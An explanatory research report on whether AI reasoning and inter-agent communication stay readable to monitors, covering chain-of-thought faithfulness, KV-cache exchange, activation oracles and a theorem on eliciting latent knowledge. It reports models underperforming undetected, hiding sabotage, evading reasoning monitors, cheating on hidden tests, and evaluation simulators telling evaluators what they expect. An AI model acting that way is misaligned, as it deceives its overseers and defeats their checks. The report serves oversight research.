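In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A or a block of data about the question that includes the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

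Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the answer. An answering model might approve co-trimoxazole because a colleague's note in the patient's file says it "should be fine", but write several paragraphs of reasoning about dose and kidney function. The log would contain both the note and the reasoning, but would not show that the note decided the answer. An engineer could discover this by rerunning the system without the note, but nothing in the reasoning would prompt her to try.

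*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because it assumes a network's computation can be written out as a step-by-step narrative. That is a fair defence of the models, but it is also a reason not to treat the text as a full explanation, and many people do treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

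### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The hints in these experiments were also very easy to use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined whether harder hints show up more in the written reasoning. METR first measured how likely a model was to work out a hint's answer without writing any reasoning. For the three Anthropic hints it replicated, every model could do this almost perfectly, so the models had little need to write about them.

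METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One required the model to count the characters in a line of Latin and add 4,002. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. The models could not use some of the clues without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

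This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's, because a model that wrote out the steps would pass even if it claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream. When METR checked only whether the models acknowledged the clue in their reasoning, they did so unreliably, even on hard clues.

The written reasoning steps may be enough for monitoring. METR had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. o3 judged correctly in 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. But if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, this detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every correct detection. The models tended to ignore the clues otherwise, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt, which may have made them mention clues more often.

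So written reasoning is good evidence about things that a model can do only by writing. Planning an attack over several days, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, probably requires writing, but recognising a pattern in blood results may not. The records subagent could register the failing kidneys without writing about them, as other models did with the professor's opinion, and METR's result gives no reason to expect otherwise.

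### Less to read in a newer model

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to track how much a reader can learn from written reasoning. They have a language model score the reasoning for legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on both. The scores describe how models reason by default, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

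*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, had already called this kind of monitoring a "fragile" opportunity that changes in training or model design could remove. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote it, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI uses a narrower measure, monitorability, which it defines as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Around the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily keep information out of it.

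OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that this controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

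OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's result, but models could become able to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

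Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Experts told Fortune in September that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its example and go further. If models write down mainly the reasoning they can't do internally, then doing more of it internally leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

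### Models that exchange caches

An investigator with the log of text messages between two model runs can see everything the receiver got from the sender, even if the sender knew more. A chain of thought is a less complete record, because the model that writes it can also use its activations. Systems that exchange activations instead of text lose this complete record, mostly in return for speed.

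They usually exchange the key-value cache, or KV cache. When a language model reads text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model stores these to use when processing later tokens, so the cache is a kind of working memory.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models, a "sharer" that supplies its understanding of a question and a "receiver" that answers:

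1. Both models read the question, and each builds its own cache.
2. A separately trained network, the fuser, matches the layers of the two models, starting from the last, and combines their caches.
3. The fuser adds the result to the receiver's cache. If *R* is the receiver's cache at some layer, *S* the sharer's and *F* the fuser, the new cache is *R* + *F*(*R*, *S*). A gate at each layer can shut the sharer's contribution out.
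4. The receiver writes its answer from the new cache.

The sharer passes its cache to the receiver instead of writing a message. With a very small receiver and three different sharers, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 9.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than when the receiver worked alone. It was also 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sharer wrote the receiver a text message. In one comparison, the cache exchange took 0.45 seconds per question and the text exchange took 1.6 seconds.

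LatentMAS, by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, also removes the written reasoning. All its agents run on the same model, and in one arrangement they act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it takes the activations of its last layer, converts them with a fixed matrix into the form that the first layer expects, and feeds them back in as the next input. It repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the results latent thoughts.
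3. The harness places the planner's whole cache, which covers both what it read and its latent thoughts, in front of the critic's.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same, and only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues report that their system was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems they compared it with, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and answered about four times as fast. Token use and speed improved more consistently than accuracy. On one set of easy science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model used 490 tokens, down from 2,085 with text, but scored 0.3 points lower.

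They also prove, under an assumption about how networks represent concepts, that putting latent thoughts into words without loss can take a very long text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio is about 377 tokens per latent thought, so 40 thoughts could need some 15,000 tokens. These figures reflect the thoughts' capacity, and the thoughts may contain far less.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

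Higher accuracy does not prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by swapping caches. The sender read four invented facts, such as which of four made-up names goes with which code word. The receiver saw only a multiple-choice question about them, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers then delivered the right cache, a cache from another example, or a cache made from facts that didn't help. KVComm, a third system, sends only some of the model's layers. With an 8-billion-parameter receiver, the shares of correct answers were:

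| System | Right cache | Cache from another example | Cache without the needed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts every time. When it delivered the wrong cache, the receiver gave the answer implied by that cache about 64% of the time, so the score fell below chance. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts through Cache-to-Cache, but they tested only one released version and do not claim that its gains on ordinary questions are false.

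On ordinary questions, which the receiver could answer alone, it hardly mattered whose cache LatentMAS delivered. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using one from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. On one set of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 15 points from the messages, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message was about a different problem.

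The hospital's engineer could test a cache much as she tests a retrieved passage, by replacing the cache with one made from the same file without the allergy letter. Nobody would have to read the cache, but she would not learn from the test what else it contained.

### Recorded but not readable

Passing whole caches might have prevented the bad answer about the two drugs. The records subagent's report left out X, but its cache would carry information about everything it had read, so the next model might have made the connection. But nobody has shown that caches would work as well for one line in a long file, which is much harder to find than four short facts.

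If the system still gave the wrong answer, its log would be harder to use. The investigator could read the patient's file and the pharmacy's bulletin, but everything recorded between them and the answer would be arrays of numbers. She could not see whether the first model had detected the danger, or whether the second had received that information and not used it. When models exchange caches instead of text, ARC's problem includes what one model has passed to another as well as what a model knows and doesn't write.

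Existing safeguards don't fill this gap. *LCGuard* (2026) notes that safety mechanisms for such systems usually check written outputs and tool actions, which leaves the caches unexamined. Some logs also omit the transfers. The data behind *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) lists the size of every LatentMAS message as zero, although the system did transmit caches. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to check the integrity of a cache in transit, but the watermark doesn't show what the cache means.

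### Tools that put activations into words

An investigator could try having another model translate the numbers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer ordinary questions about activations. An oracle is typically a copy of the model under study with some further training. Its prompt contains placeholders, which the harness fills with the activations, followed by a question such as "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracles could answer kinds of questions quite unlike those in their training, including some about information the visible text did not state.

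An oracle is a reporter in ARC's sense, so its answers need the same scrutiny. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, a model could work out everything in the descriptions of activations from the original input alone.

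An oracle like this would be little better than a human simulator for the patient with failing kidneys. It would reconstruct the blood results, find nothing a specialist would recognise, and report nothing unusual.

Some checks can identify a poor oracle. An engineer can ask it the same question with the original text but no activations and see whether it does just as well, or she can replace the activations with those from another patient. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave the oracle the two possible answers in both orders, because an oracle may be more likely to choose the option it read last. A "no" from an oracle is harder to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

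Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, avoid free-form answers. Their reader chooses among listed options, which makes it cheap to run and easier to score. In one test, a sender received private facts, passed on a cache and also made a public statement. The reader answered 16 questions from the cache, and the researchers worked out which answers the public statement implied. They then computed

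Γ = average over the questions of log *p*(implied answer, given the cache),

and raised an alarm when Γ was too low. They set the threshold so that about 5% of honest messages would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the method detected 93.1% of the cases in which someone had substituted a cache with a different fact in it. A classifier that looked at the cache without comparing it with the statement did no better than chance, because there was nothing odd about the substituted cache itself.

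The hospital could use such a reader to compare a subagent's written report with the cache it passed on. If the report listed no allergies but the reader found one in the cache, a person could check the file. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had thousands of correct answers to train on because they built their episodes from invented facts. As with a probe, the hospital would have such answers for allergies but not for the failing kidneys.

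The reader also sees only a compressed version of the cache. If *f* is the compression, a change *d* to the cache *m* leaves the reader's answers exactly the same whenever *f*(*m* + *d*) = *f*(*m*). The receiving model reads the full cache, so such a change may still affect what it does. When the researchers deliberately altered caches by as little as 1%, they changed the receiver's answer and passed the check in about 70% of cases. Accidental errors are unlikely to do both, but the result shows that a good score on ordinary messages is no guarantee against a sender with an incentive to hide something.

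### Keeping the interfaces readable

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by having components communicate only in text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey that mostly favours exchanging activations, calls readable messages essential for debugging, auditing and safety review. It reports that the field has settled on using text where people need oversight, such as in final answers, and activations for signals between agents. For elicitation, however, the signals between agents are the ones that most need to be readable, because the allergy letter and the warning about X disappeared between components, and the doctor could already read the final answer.

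In *HyLaT* (2026), agents exchange text and activations together, and attention patterns inside the models suggest that they draw on both when writing the final answer. An investigator who read only the text could not assume that it was the whole message.

Under a text-only rule, a system that switched back to text would write three to six times as many tokens and take about four times as long, going by the figures for LatentMAS. It may lose less accuracy than the reported gains suggest, since Cheng and colleagues found that the content of the messages made little difference on questions the receiver could answer alone. The loss could be larger where one agent needs facts that only another agent has, although the sender can put those facts into text if instructed to.

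The rule would also leave the sender's silent reasoning unread. The hospital can't limit that reasoning itself, because doing so depends on how its supplier builds and trains the model. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. He worried that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

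A hospital that asks about one patient at a time can easily wait a few more seconds per answer, but a fourfold difference in running time gives a company that runs millions of agents a strong reason to abandon text, especially if its competitors already have.

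## A weather reporter with full logs: can honest reporting be trained or built in?

Even if all the components exchange text, nobody can read a model's silent reasoning, so a developer would also want to train the model to report honestly what it has worked out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee honest reporting. The theorem concerns a single model but can be extended to a system with a log.

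### What the developers can reward

Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Each report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers can read it too. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the other measurements, so the AI and the developers can both use them to guess at it.

Friedl and colleagues draw this situation as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. Let *Y* be sunshine, *M* the three measurements, *Q* the question, *D* the AI's answer and *U* the reward. The arrows are:

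- *Y* → *M*: sunshine affects the measurements.
- *M*, *Q* → *D*: the AI reads the report and the question before it answers.
- *M*, *Q*, *D* → *U*: the reward depends on the report, the question and the answer.

No arrow runs from *Y* to *U*, because developers cannot base a reward on something they don't observe. They can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they can only compare an answer about sunshine with their own guess.

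The diagram gives four terms an exact meaning:

- A variable is *observable* at a decision if an arrow runs from it into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking.
- A *training strategy* consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data under conditions they can arrange, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.
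- An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest expected reward under every change in conditions, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge.
- An answer *y* is *honest* if P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other answer *y*′, where *o* is what the agent observes and P is the probability in the agent's own model of the world.

An honest answer can therefore be false. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He overrules them and gets the call wrong, but he is honest. The definition also ignores confidence, since it requires only the agent's best guess. A model that assigns a 51% probability to a drug being safe can honestly answer "safe", but a doctor would also want to know the probability.

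### Two agents with the same reward

Suppose the sun shines on 40% of days, and the rain gauge reads dry on 95% of sunny days and 30% of other days. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores temperature and wind. After a dry reading, the probability of sunshine is

0.4 × 0.95 ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30) ≈ 0.68,

or 68%. After a wet reading it is about 5%. Now suppose that leaves block the gauge, so that it reads dry whatever the weather. A dry reading then carries no information, and the probability of sunshine goes back to 40%. If the AI has learned of the blockage but the person evaluating its answers has not, their best guesses differ:

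| Gauge | Reading | AI's honest answer to "Was it sunny?" | Evaluator's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Dry | Yes | Yes |
| Working | Wet | No | No |
| Blocked | Dry | No | Yes |

Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. It is a more general version of ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program. If the gauge works throughout training, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator earn exactly the same reward.

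The theorem supposes that the reward is for agreeing with the evaluator, who makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under other conditions. It also supposes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Then the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare two rewards. One pays for the answer that the agent's evidence makes most probable, and the other pays for the evaluator's answer.
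2. In training, the evaluator makes no mistakes, so the same answers earn the most under both rewards.
3. Take an agent that always earns the most under the reward for agreement, whatever the conditions. In training it also earns the most under the reward for the most probable answer, so it counts as robustly capable there.
4. An indifferent strategy may return this agent. When the gauge is blocked, it answers "yes" although it believes "no".

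"No mistakes" here means the evaluator's guess is the best one the agent's evidence supports. The evaluator can still be wrong about the sun, as anyone with only a rain gauge would sometimes be.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if training includes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. Suppose the gauge was blocked on some of the training days, and the AI knew which ones but the evaluator did not. The AI would then get the most reward by answering "yes" on all of those days. Random mistakes do less damage. If the evaluator ticked the wrong box one time in twenty, with no pattern, the honest answer would still get the most reward on average.

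### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. This result suits ARC's worst-case standard but is less useful to a developer who would accept 99% reliability.

The proof also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. Once the proof has shown that the evaluation simulator does as well in training as the honest agent, the conclusion follows almost by definition. Real training favours some networks over others, and the theorem would not apply if a developer could show that training favours honest ones. ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to make training favour honest networks.

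Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them, so "sunshine" means the same to both. This makes their result stronger, because the assumption removes what ARC saw as the core difficulty, yet there is still no guarantee of honesty.

### Adding a retriever, a subagent and a log

Friedl and colleagues do not discuss systems with several components, so the following extension is original to this report. Suppose the weather service keeps an archive of maintenance notices, one of which records the blocked gauge. A retriever searches the archive, a subagent reads the results and writes a short report, and the answering component reads that report along with the measurements.

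Let *R* be the passages that the retriever returns, *T* the subagent's report, *L* a log that copies both, and *E* the evaluator's best guess, on which the reward depends. Only the answering component is being trained, so *R* and *T* are chance variables. The new arrows are *R* → *T* → *D* for the work, *R* → *L* and *T* → *L* for the log, and *L* → *E* if the evaluator reads the log.

| Variable | For an evaluator with only the measurements | For an evaluator who also reads the log |
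|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Observable | Observable |
| Passages retrieved | Latent | Observable |
| Subagent's report | Latent | Observable |
| Sunshine | Latent | Latent |

With the log, the developers can check answers to "Did the retriever return a notice about the gauge?" and "Did the subagent mention it?" and reward the true ones. As long as the log is accurate, the evaluator is never wrong about these questions, so an evaluation simulator gives the same answers as an honest agent. The theorem then does not apply to these questions, because it requires that the evaluator err under some conditions.

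This depends on the log staying accurate under every condition that might arise. A harness that cuts a passage before logging it, or an agent that writes a false entry, changes *L* without changing *R*. The evaluator is then wrong about what the retriever returned, and the theorem applies again, even to a question that anyone could have answered with a better log. The evaluator also has to read the log, or there is no arrow from *L* to *E*. OpenAI had stored the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the contents remained latent for its staff while nobody was reading them.

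The log also helps with sunshine, though less completely. An evaluator who reads the notice about the gauge lowers her estimate from 68% to 40% and rewards the answer "no", so the log removes one set of conditions under which she would be wrong. But suppose the answering component can recognise an overcast day from tiny temperature fluctuations that no meteorologist can interpret. The evaluator has the same readings but can't use them. Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem with a drone that streams its laser measurements to a person who sees every point but can't interpret them. On such overcast days, the evaluator's guess can differ from the AI's belief even with a perfect log, and training may still produce the evaluation simulator.

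In the hospital, the allergy letter corresponds to *R* and the failing kidneys to sunshine.

The weather service could install sunshine recorders at some stations, which would make *Y* observable there. But the AI might then learn to predict what a recorder would show instead of reporting whether the sun is out. If volcanic ash covered the recorders, they would show no sun on a bright day, and the AI might answer "no" even though it knew the sun was out.

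Honesty is also not enough if the subagent leaves the notice out of its report. The answering component then sees only a dry gauge and honestly answers "sunny", so the developers have to fix the hand-off instead.

In many real systems, the answering component also chooses what to search for, so its decisions affect *R*, the log and finally the evaluator. The theorem about predictable mistakes doesn't cover such systems, because it assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing relevant except its own reward. The impossibility theorem still holds, because its proof requires only that an evaluation simulator exists.

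### Looking at the calculation

An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can behave identically in training but must compute their answers differently. A method that examines activations could therefore select the honest agent, so the training strategy would no longer be indifferent between the two. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work.

*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents what the model knows. It then strengthens that direction while the model answers:

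*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*,

where *h* is the activations at one layer, *v* the direction and λ the strength. To choose λ, the method tries several values on questions for which the model's latent knowledge is already known, and keeps the value that gives the most right answers.

Relying on questions with known answers brings back the original difficulty. If the questions all come from days when the gauge worked, a direction that represents "what the evaluator would conclude" fits the known answers as well as one that represents the truth. An engineer could add questions from days when she secretly blocked the gauge herself, but, as in ARC's game, a simulator of someone who knows everything she knows would still answer them correctly.

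*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an honest persona within the model, which a special piece of text activates. The researchers tested it on models that had learned to exploit invented flaws in their training rewards, and it detected this behaviour with 96% accuracy. The persona even described some of the flaws in an empty conversation, which is good evidence that it can draw on knowledge the model would not normally report. But another model wrote the training data, and the researchers accept that the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts as a result. It might, for instance, report what that other model would have flagged. To use it on the kidney patient, we would need to know how it performs when no available model could write the right answer.

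### Making honest translation useful

A developer could also design the system so that honest translation improves its predictions. For example, they could freeze a network that imitates human thinking and force the predictor to do part of its computation in that network.

Suppose the predictor has 90 steps to work out tomorrow's weather. It runs for 30 steps, and then a trained encoder puts the predictor's representation of the situation into the human imitator, which runs for another 30. A decoder returns the result to the predictor, which uses the last 30 steps to make its forecast. When someone asks a question, the encoder puts the predictor's final state into the human imitator again, and a simple reporter reads the answer from there.

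If the encoder passed on only the raw measurements, the human imitator would spend its 30 steps repeating inferences the predictor had already made, and the forecast would be less accurate. If the encoder instead passed on "the gauge is blocked and the sky is overcast", the imitator could use those steps to improve the forecast. Training for accurate forecasts would therefore favour real translation over simulation. The developer can also randomly vary the length and timing of the human imitator's turn, which makes it harder for the encoder to translate well while the system is thinking but badly when it is answering. After training, the predictor can use all 90 steps itself, so the design need not make its forecasts less accurate.

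However, an encoder can be useful to a human imitator without being honest. It could provide readings from instruments that don't exist, such as a sunshine recorder at every station, calculated from the predictor's latent knowledge. Under ordinary conditions, these readings would help the human imitator reach the right answers. But when ash falls, the encoder would calculate what an ash-covered recorder would show. The human imitator would conclude there was no sun, and the reporter would repeat this, contradicting the predictor's latent knowledge that the sky was clear. The design also assumes a perfect imitation of human thinking, which nobody has built.

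*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to build honesty in through the training data. Its Scientist AI would estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed dataset, and its training would never reward an answer for its effects on people. Before training, a separate process would rewrite most sources as reports of what someone said or wrote. "It was sunny" in a station's diary would become "the observer wrote that it was sunny", while "it was sunny" would remain a hypothesis about the world with its own probability. Users would ask about the hypothesis, so in principle a system that predicts perfectly what people write would not simply repeat it to them.

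This makes explicit the distinction that an evaluation simulator ignores. But Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for the rewriting process, not an algorithm. They also accept that a hypothesis must get its meaning from the wider pattern of evidence, not from its wording alone. If "it was sunny" came to mean "a careful observer would have written that it was sunny", the new grammar would hide the problem instead of solving it. Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply equally to systems such as an earlier version of the Scientist AI. Ward is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is probably smaller than the titles suggest. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty, and Bengio and colleagues look for a kind of training that does not rely on such feedback.

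### Separating the reasoner from the report writer

Developers who avoid rewarding or punishing a chain of thought may still change it by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that rewarding final answers for looking good also affects the reasoning, because a model normally uses many of the same weights to produce both. A model that learned to omit awkward facts from its answers might then start omitting them from its reasoning. The position paper presents this as an argument rather than an experimental result.

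A developer could respond by using two models. One reasons about the question and passes its notes to the other, which writes the report for the user. Training for tone and tact then changes only the report writer's weights. In the hospital, the reasoner could write bluntly in its notes that a colleague's advice was wrong, the report writer could phrase this politely, and the log would contain both versions.

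Separate weights are not enough if the reasoner's reward depends on how much people like the report. Suppose reports that mention uncertainty receive low ratings. The reasoner can then raise its reward by leaving the uncertainty out of its notes, so that the report writer never sees it. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward the reasoner for something else, such as giving correct answers to questions that someone can check, but nobody can check the answers to questions about sunshine. The split also doesn't reveal conclusions that the reasoner reaches without writing them down, and it adds another hand-off at which the report writer can drop a fact.

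In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage training can do when it acts directly on the reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate its reasoning for coverage and legibility. The combined score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4, over 200 training steps.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed much more when training rewarded it for both passing visible programming tests and evading a monitor that read its reasoning. It ended up cheating on 86.3% of tasks by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of this cheating. Reasoning can therefore become almost useless to a monitor, but these figures don't measure how much training pressure on answers alone affects the reasoning.

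Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage. Their method samples several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its output, and rewards reasoning that makes its own output easier to predict. For a chain of thought *z*ᵢ that led to output *o*ᵢ, the reward is

*r*ᵢ = (1 ÷ length of *o*ᵢ) × [log P(*o*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ) − log(average of P(*o*ᵢ | *z*ₖ) over all the samples)].

Suppose the weather reporter writes four chains of thought, and only one of them mentions the blocked gauge. If the answer "no" has a probability of 0.9 after that one and 0.3 after each of the others, the average is 0.45 and the reward for a one-token answer is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about the answer. The full method also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of thought.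 This makes it costly for the model to invent a private code. The results for the model that had learned to hide its cheating were:

| Model | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

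This is a considerable recovery, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. For the model that had learned to be brief, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost score on science questions while keeping about 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6%. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

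A further problem for eliciting latent knowledge is that the method rewards reasoning for being informative about the output rather than about what the model believes. An evaluation simulator that knows the gauge is blocked could write "The gauge is dry, so it was probably sunny" and then answer "yes". That reasoning predicts the answer very well but omits the crucial fact that the gauge is blocked.

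### Telling the model who is checking

The theorem assumes that the AI cannot tell from the training rewards whether the developers want the truth or the evaluator's opinion. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make this clear by attaching a description of the evaluator to every training example, so that the model can attribute errors in the feedback to that evaluator. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training.

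In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each article with its slant. They then asked the model for articles labelled "UNBIASED", a label that had never appeared in training. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, although it refused requests more often. So the labels limited the harm from slanted data but did not make the model more even-handed than the original.

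The other experiment comes closer to the weather reporter. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, and in training *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label that described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all:

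| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine six runs in which the model learned to respond strongly to the label and three in which it kept agreeing with users.

The reward also made the test easier than it looks. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it, so the lower half of the training range rewarded the truth. The model only had to continue that pattern. Developers who train a model to answer questions about sunshine have no examples like these to give it.

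A logged system could at least provide a range of real evaluators. For the same question, one could see only the measurements, another could also read the subagent's report, and a third could read the whole log. The weather service could label each training example with what its evaluator could see, then ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who can observe everything. But no such evaluator has ever graded an example, so the theorem still allows the model to report either what it believes about the sun or what a person with an even longer log would conclude.
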